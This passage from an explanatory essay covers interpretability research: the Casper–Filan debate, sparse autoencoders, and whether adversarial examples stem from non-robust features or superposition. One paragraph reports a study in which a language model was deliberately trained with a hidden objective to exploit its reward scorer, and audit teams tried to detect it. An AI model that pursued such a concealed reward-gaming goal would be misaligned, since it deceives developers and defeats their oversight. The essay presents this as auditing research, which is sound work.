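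Forming the hypothesis is harder, because the researcher is in effect writing a program that describes the network. Computer scientists have worked for decades on getting machines to write programs from a description of a task (program synthesis), from examples of inputs and outputs (program induction) or from code in another language (translation). All three remained difficult. Casper argues that interpretability researchers avoided this difficulty by studying tasks so simple that a person could guess the program. There is little reason to train a neural network for a task when a person can easily write the program.

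Filan replied that researchers have all three sources of information at once, including every weight in the network, and that they may not need a complete translation. A type checker flags certain mistakes in a program, such as adding a number to a word, without working out everything the program does. A similar tool might flag parts of a network that deserve a closer look. Casper called this idea probably one of the best ways forward, but couldn't think of good existing examples.

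Filan also defended toy problems because they may teach researchers which kinds of structure make a network understandable, and developers could then build in that structure. Casper was also keen on this, and was surprised that so few people combined methods for making networks more interpretable from the start, such as adversarial training and sparser connections. He expects some loss of performance but doesn't know how much.

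### Two secret rules

In the seventh post of the sequence, Casper set a challenge to test mechanistic interpretability on a problem its practitioners hadn't chosen. He trained two small networks on secret labelling rules and asked people to recover the rules from them. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first problem and, with some reservations, the second. Each problem took them about 24 working hours, plus a few days of further tests and writing up.

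*Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), by Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, describes a network that sorted images of handwritten digits into two groups. In one layer of 200 neurons, 48 responded to a particular image of a "1", 31 responded to its negative, and 121 did nothing useful. The network gave one label to images that strongly resembled either the "1" or its negative, and the other label to everything in between. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn measured resemblance by the product $x \cdot (c - \tfrac{1}{2})$, where $x$ is the image and $c$ is the "1". Casper had used the total pixel-by-pixel difference from $c$. If $c$ is purely black and white, that difference equals a constant minus twice Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's product, so the two rules are practically the same.

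They then tested the explanation by switching off the neurons that detected the negative. The network's performance on images resembling the negative fell to chance, while its performance on images resembling the "1" barely changed. Under causal scrubbing, the network kept 93% to 94% of its original answers. Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability and said he had expected the challenges to take longer to solve.

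By Casper's own standard, though, the win is flawed because a simpler method also found the rule. He had published the image of the "1" as a hint, and one person used it to find the rule by playing with the network, without any mechanistic interpretability. Casper regretted giving the hint and was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it.

The other network was a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It took two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and returned 0 or 1. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that it had mostly memorised the pattern of answers. It applied two learned filters to the pair of numbers and returned 1 when the pair passed both. Causal scrubbing also supported this account, with about 94% of answers still correct, but the account didn't reveal Casper's rule, a contrived series of inequalities and remainders. They argued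 that nobody could recover the rule from the network because the network had never learned it.

Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk". He took it as evidence against the hope that networks contain neat programs to be discovered, and against the hope that people could learn new science by reading what a model knows. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't see it as a loss, since they had wanted to understand the model and now largely did. They seem to be right about debugging, because an engineer needs to know what the network does, and an explanation based on Casper's rule would have been wrong about that. But the solution took 24 hours of skilled work on a very small network, so it doesn't ease Casper's worry about scale.

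### Sparse autoencoders and the practical turn

From 2023, much of the field hoped to make progress with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list, ideally each with a single meaning a person can recognise. The method seemed able to automate some of the guessing that Casper had said would not scale.

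In May 2024 Casper published a list of ten things that Anthropic's next paper on the method might achieve, with a probability for each. The probabilities implied that it would achieve about 3.7 of them, and he judged that it achieved three. He praised the experiments, which included finding features relevant to safety and using features to steer the model. But the researchers hadn't compared their edits with simpler ways of changing a model, and he wanted them to list their intended edits before they began. He also wondered whether the company's publicity for such work served its image more than safety. Commenters replied that the researchers had been open about how much remained unsolved, which Casper accepted as basically fair. They also said it was valuable to learn that the method worked on a large model at all.

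Later that year he was more hopeful. A forecasting market gave a 63% chance that sparse autoencoders or similar methods would beat other techniques on a practical task within a year, and Casper thought this was too low. Later evidence was discouraging. *MIB*, a 2025 benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, tested how well different methods locate the variables that a model uses in a computation. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the model's activations, while methods trained with labelled examples did better. The field had not already studied two of the benchmark's four tasks, which partly addresses Casper's complaint about hand-picked problems.

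Nanda's views changed as well. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said he had learned little from the first half of 2024, which his team spent improving sparse autoencoders on mediocre metrics. In another case he described, the method that worked was subtracting the difference between a model's activations on a single pair of prompts. In July 2025 he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely and saw interpretability as one useful tool among many. That is close to Casper's position, although Nanda is optimistic because he thinks partial understanding can already be useful.

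Casper joined researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere in writing the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The survey presents the study of a network's mechanisms as a means to concrete scientific and engineering goals. Progress towards those goals has been uneven. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* reported that attempts to use the field's maps of features for practical work, such as detecting lies, had generally failed to beat simpler methods, but that the field was starting to feel exciting again.

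One of the more realistic tests so far resembles the trojan benchmark, but with a hidden goal instead of a hidden trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors in the automated scoring system that developers use to reward good answers. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about this objective. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and found the objective using sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find it. Access clearly helped, but these teams could search the training data as well as look inside the model, so their success doesn't show that they needed interpretability.

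## Why networks can be fooled: useful features or superposition

Automating more of the work of explaining a network might ease Casper's worry about scale. Automation would help less if networks rely on patterns that people cannot see, because an explanation in human terms would then always leave something out. Whether networks rely on such patterns is part of a long dispute about why pixel-level attacks work.

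Suppose an invisible change to a photo of a dog makes a network label it a cat. The change may exploit a bug, a quirk of that network that has nothing to do with cats. Or it may add a feature that helps tell cats from dogs, although no person would notice it.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

The best-known evidence for the second view comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, such as a score for furriness. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

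$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst possible change $\delta$ from a set $\Delta$ of small permitted changes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even with $\gamma = 0$, so a tiny change can make it point to the wrong label. To find out whether networks use such features, Ilyas and coauthors ran this experiment:

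1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. They took each training image, say of a dog, and changed its pixels very slightly until the classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, such as "cat".
3. They relabelled the image "cat", although it still looked like a dog.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone.
5. They tested the new network on clean, correctly labelled photographs.

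If the changes were meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new network should have learned nothing about real cats. When the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, the new network classified 63.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network with ordinary training. In a harder version, each class had its own fixed wrong label, so that, for example, all dogs were labeled "cat". A network that learned these labels from the dogs' ordinary appearance would call every clean dog a cat. The new network still scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from the invisible changes.

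Non-robust features could also explain why an attack on one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data would tend to learn the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the fixed-label images, and attacks on the original classifier transferred most often to the kinds that had learned most from those images. They conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

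### Some adversarial examples are bugs

A tiny change towards "cat" may also slightly strengthen visible cat features, and a network could learn from them. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this possibility with a linear classifier that could use only robust features. After training on the random-label images, it classified 23.5% of clean images correctly, so visible features explain some of that result. A more powerful classifier might have learned more from them. After training on the fixed-label images, it got only 6.8% right, which is worse than guessing. The fixed-label result is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, even though its headline accuracy is lower.

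Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that do look like bugs. Each one had to fool one network while ten others, trained for the same task, still gave the right answer. Only 0.8% of these attacks transferred to a freshly trained network, compared with 52.1% of ordinary ones. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-label experiment with them, the new network classified 2.5% of clean images correctly. With ordinary attacks, the network got 23.7% right, below the original 43.7%, and more often relied on the visible features and gave the wrong label. How much a network learns from invisible features evidently depends on the details of the attack.

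Nakkiran also trained a network that was easy to fool on a task with no non-robust features. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. After the network had memorised the wrong labels, changing each pixel by 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. A simple classifier for the same task could withstand changes of 0.9. Ilyas and coauthors replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their argument only required that some do, because networks would then remain vulnerable even if every bug were fixed.

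Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) also cast doubt on how useful these features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, they made images that contained only a standard classifier's non-robust features, and trained networks on them in several ways. On one dataset, a network that learned from labels kept 64.5% of the accuracy it would have had with ordinary images, while a diffusion model, which learns without labels, kept 14.1%. With robust features, both kept more than 85%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts for one style of training. That makes them less informative about the objects pictured, but an engineer debugging a classifier trained on labels still needs to know about them.

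### Casper's verdict and Filan's reply

In the ninth post of his sequence, Casper reviewed seven kinds of evidence and concluded that adversarial examples are mostly features rather than bugs. He gave the most weight to the relabelling experiment. He accepted Nakkiran's attacks as proof that bugs exist, but pointed out that they appear only when someone adds a term to the objective to produce them. He called three other findings inconclusive. One was the transfer of attacks between networks, which could happen because both networks learned the same bug from the same task.

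Casper infers that, at least in vision, people may never fully understand a non-robust network through features that make intuitive sense to them. A full explanation may still be possible in other terms. He sees this as another reason to rely less on people reverse-engineering networks and to work more on networks that are robust and interpretable from the start.

Filan questioned how much follows from this. A pattern in mathematics can look random until someone proves a theorem that explains it, and each step of the proof may be easy to grasp. A network's response to apparent noise might likewise have an explanation built from intuitive facts. Casper said this made sense, and that he had meant only that people cannot look at these patterns and describe them in words. Explaining them would take a different basic vocabulary, perhaps one that included particular perturbations, and probably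 a lot of automation.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) gives some support to Filan's suggestion. It describes non-robust features that respond to small patterns which look meaningless alone but are entangled with the patterns behind robust features. If many non-robust features are like this, a researcher could explain them through the visible features they accompany. The paper also allows that some dataset artefacts may have no such connection, and Casper's pessimism seems right for those.

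### How superposition could make a network vulnerable

The main rival explanation is superposition, which Casper treats as a version of the bug view. The activations of a layer with 512 neurons are a list of 512 numbers, or a point in a 512-dimensional space. Researchers often assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in that space. At most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another, so if a network represents more features than that, some of them must overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues note in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026) that ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, has to separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes with only 512 dimensions.

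When the network reads off the strength of feature $j$, it gets

$$v_j^{\top} h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^{\top} v_i)$$

where $h$ is the layer's activations, $a_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, and $v_i$ is its direction, with length 1. The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small because most features are absent from most images.

An attacker can make the interference between features large. Suppose 100 features each overlap the readout for "cat" by 0.1. Shifting each of them by 0.05 in the right direction moves the readout by $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.5$. Shifts in random directions would mostly cancel, typically moving the readout by about 0.05. How much the attacker gains from overlap depends on how the attack is limited. With a limit of 0.05 per feature, overlap raises the largest possible movement from 0.05 to 0.55. With a limit on the overall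 length of the change, overlap raises it by only about 40%, because even without overlap the attacker could put the whole change into the "cat" feature.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, looked for this effect in very small networks that squeeze a list of artificial features through a narrow layer and then try to reconstruct it. The rarer the features were, the more of them a network packed in. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension:

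$$\frac{\lVert W\rVert_F^2}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the width of the narrow layer and $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Each feature that the network learns has a direction of length about 1, so this sum is roughly the number of features learned.

Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice. They noted that this explanation would also predict that robust networks perform worse and are easier to interpret, since a network would have to give up some features to avoid interference. In their brief experiments, adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating superposition required attacks 80% as large as the input.

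### The argument in the comments

Casper raised four objections to this evidence:

- It shows only a correlation. A network with more features may be easier to fool simply because an attacker has more features to exploit.
- The measure may be misleading. In many networks, someone could double a layer's weights, and so quadruple the supposed number of features, without changing any answers.
- Researchers usually set a network's starting weights according to its width, and Casper couldn't find out how Elhage and coauthors had done so.
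- If superposition causes vulnerability and narrow layers have more of it, deep, narrow networks should be easier to fool than shallow, wide ones of the same size and performance. Huang and colleagues had found the opposite in 2022. Casper considered this the most important objection.

A commenter answered the point about the measure by explaining that the toy networks use the same weights to compress and reconstruct the features, so rescaling the weights changes the output. Casper said he hadn't had this in mind. The commenter agreed that the measure wouldn't work for other kinds of network.

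Xander Davies disputed the claim about narrow networks. He would expect a deep network and a wide one to have similar amounts of superposition if they learn the same features with the same number of neurons. Casper replied that a thin layer must hold more information per neuron if it represents the same amount about an image. That holds for a single layer, but a deep network need not represent everything in every layer. Huang and colleagues' result would be evidence against the superposition explanation only if their narrow networks had more superposition, which neither Casper nor Davies established.

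Casper also complained to Filan that work on superposition repeats older research on disentanglement, which tries to give each concept its own neuron or direction. His example was an Anthropic paper on an activation function that makes neurons compete. Disentanglement researchers already knew that such competition helps. Filan answered that one of the original superposition papers discusses the connection, and that the Anthropic paper hardly reinvented the idea, since it uses the older field's term for the competition, "lateral inhibition". Casper granted that the Anthropic researchers probably knew the earlier work, but he worried that other AI safety researchers would hear about this one technique and miss the rest of the older research.

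### Newer experiments

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025), of the interpretability company Goodfire, set out to test whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability. They give four lines of evidence, one of which is theoretical. Superposition would explain why attacks look like noise, since an attacker nudges many features whose only connection is that they overlap the target. It could also explain the relabelling experiment, if the invisible changes carry overlapping combinations of useful features.

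Two lines of evidence come from toy models that squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these models, varying how rare the features were. More superposition generally meant more vulnerability, apart from a dip where features settled into opposite pairs. When they made the models robust through adversarial training, superposition fell. The ordinary model they examined had about twice as much interference between features as its robust counterpart.

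The remaining evidence comes from ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. No one can count the true features in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on its activations and used the reconstruction error as a sign of superposition. The error was lower for more robust networks. In the last group of layers, a strong attack also increased the number of active autoencoder features from about 126 to 351, as the theory predicts, but a weaker attack had almost no effect there. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network and test whether robustness changed too. Methods from the disentanglement literature might be worth trying for this, which would make Casper's complaint relevant in practice.

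Stevinson and colleagues came closer to predicting individual attacks. In their toy task, a network receives evidence for several classes and must name the class with the most. The evidence passes through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. They proved that the best small change for moving an input from class $j$ to class $k$ is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Attacks found by ordinary optimisation matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

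The toy models also suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When features occurred independently in the data, networks with different random starting weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred in pairs, 33% did. When correlations linked all the classes, the networks arranged the features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

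A group that replicated the toy experiments in 2026 confirmed the main trends, though some magnitudes differed. They also tested random changes as a control. These have a similarity of about 0 to the predicted attack, but the ones that happened to fool the smallest network had a similarity of 0.64, so some of the match with the prediction comes from what any successful attack must do. Their results also help address Casper's worry that an attacker simply has more features to exploit, because the compressed networks were easier to fool even though they had fewer classes. Networks with four classes in two dimensions resisted attack on 79.5% of inputs, compared with 97.3% for networks with five classes in five dimensions.

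The evidence from real photographs is less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output, and used the overlap between classes to predict an attack's side effects. For example, an attack that made a classifier label a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". When the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89, but the classifier was only 58.7% accurate. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong weight decay, a common training penalty that keeps weights small, raised the correlation to 0.79 without an added narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that vulnerability can have other causes.

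Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a result that doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate $p_i$, the share of total activation that goes to feature $i$. The number of effective features is then

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

If 100 features have equal shares, $F$ is 100, and if one feature has nearly the entire share, $F$ is close to 1. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. In toy models, where the correct value is known, the measure had a 0.94 correlation with that value.

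If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that its effect depends on the task and the network. Adversarial training increased the number of effective features on simple tasks with plenty of capacity, while making the network more robust, but decreased the number on harder tasks or in smaller networks. They saw this pattern in several kinds of network, including ResNet-18, on real but fairly simple image datasets.

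ImageNet is a much harder task, so the fall in superposition that Gorton and Lewis inferred there may be compatible with this. Their toy models also offer a possible explanation for the increase. Some robust models were harder to fool than their amount of superposition would suggest, so Gorton and Lewis conjectured that how the overlaps are arranged matters, as well as how much overlap there is. A network might then gain features and still become more robust, if the new overlaps are hard to exploit. So far, the superposition explanation has good causal evidence in toy models but only indirect evidence in realistic image classifiers.

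### Reading an attack under each account

The two accounts suggest different ways to interpret an attack, though what follows is inference that none of these experiments tested on feature-level adversaries. If pixel-level attacks mostly use non-robust features, the noise contains real information about the training data that people can't read. Feature-level adversaries would miss much of this information, because an image generator tends to produce recognisable pictures. An engineer who collected many of these adversaries could end up with an accurate but incomplete list of faults.

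If superposition is responsible, there may be no single pattern in the noise to understand. The noise would be a sum of small pushes on unrelated features, and it would be more useful to learn which features overlap. A feature-level attack could then mislead an engineer about the cause of a mistake. When a traffic light makes a network label a bee as a fly, the network may have learned from its training photographs that coloured circles go with flies, or its direction for coloured circles may happen to overlap its direction for flies. It would be correct either way that coloured circles push the network towards "fly", but the engineer would find the cause in the training photographs only in the first case.

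Retraining the network from different random weights might help to tell the two explanations apart, since an association in the data should usually reappear. The test wouldn't be conclusive, because the toy models trained on strongly correlated data developed almost the same overlaps between features every time.
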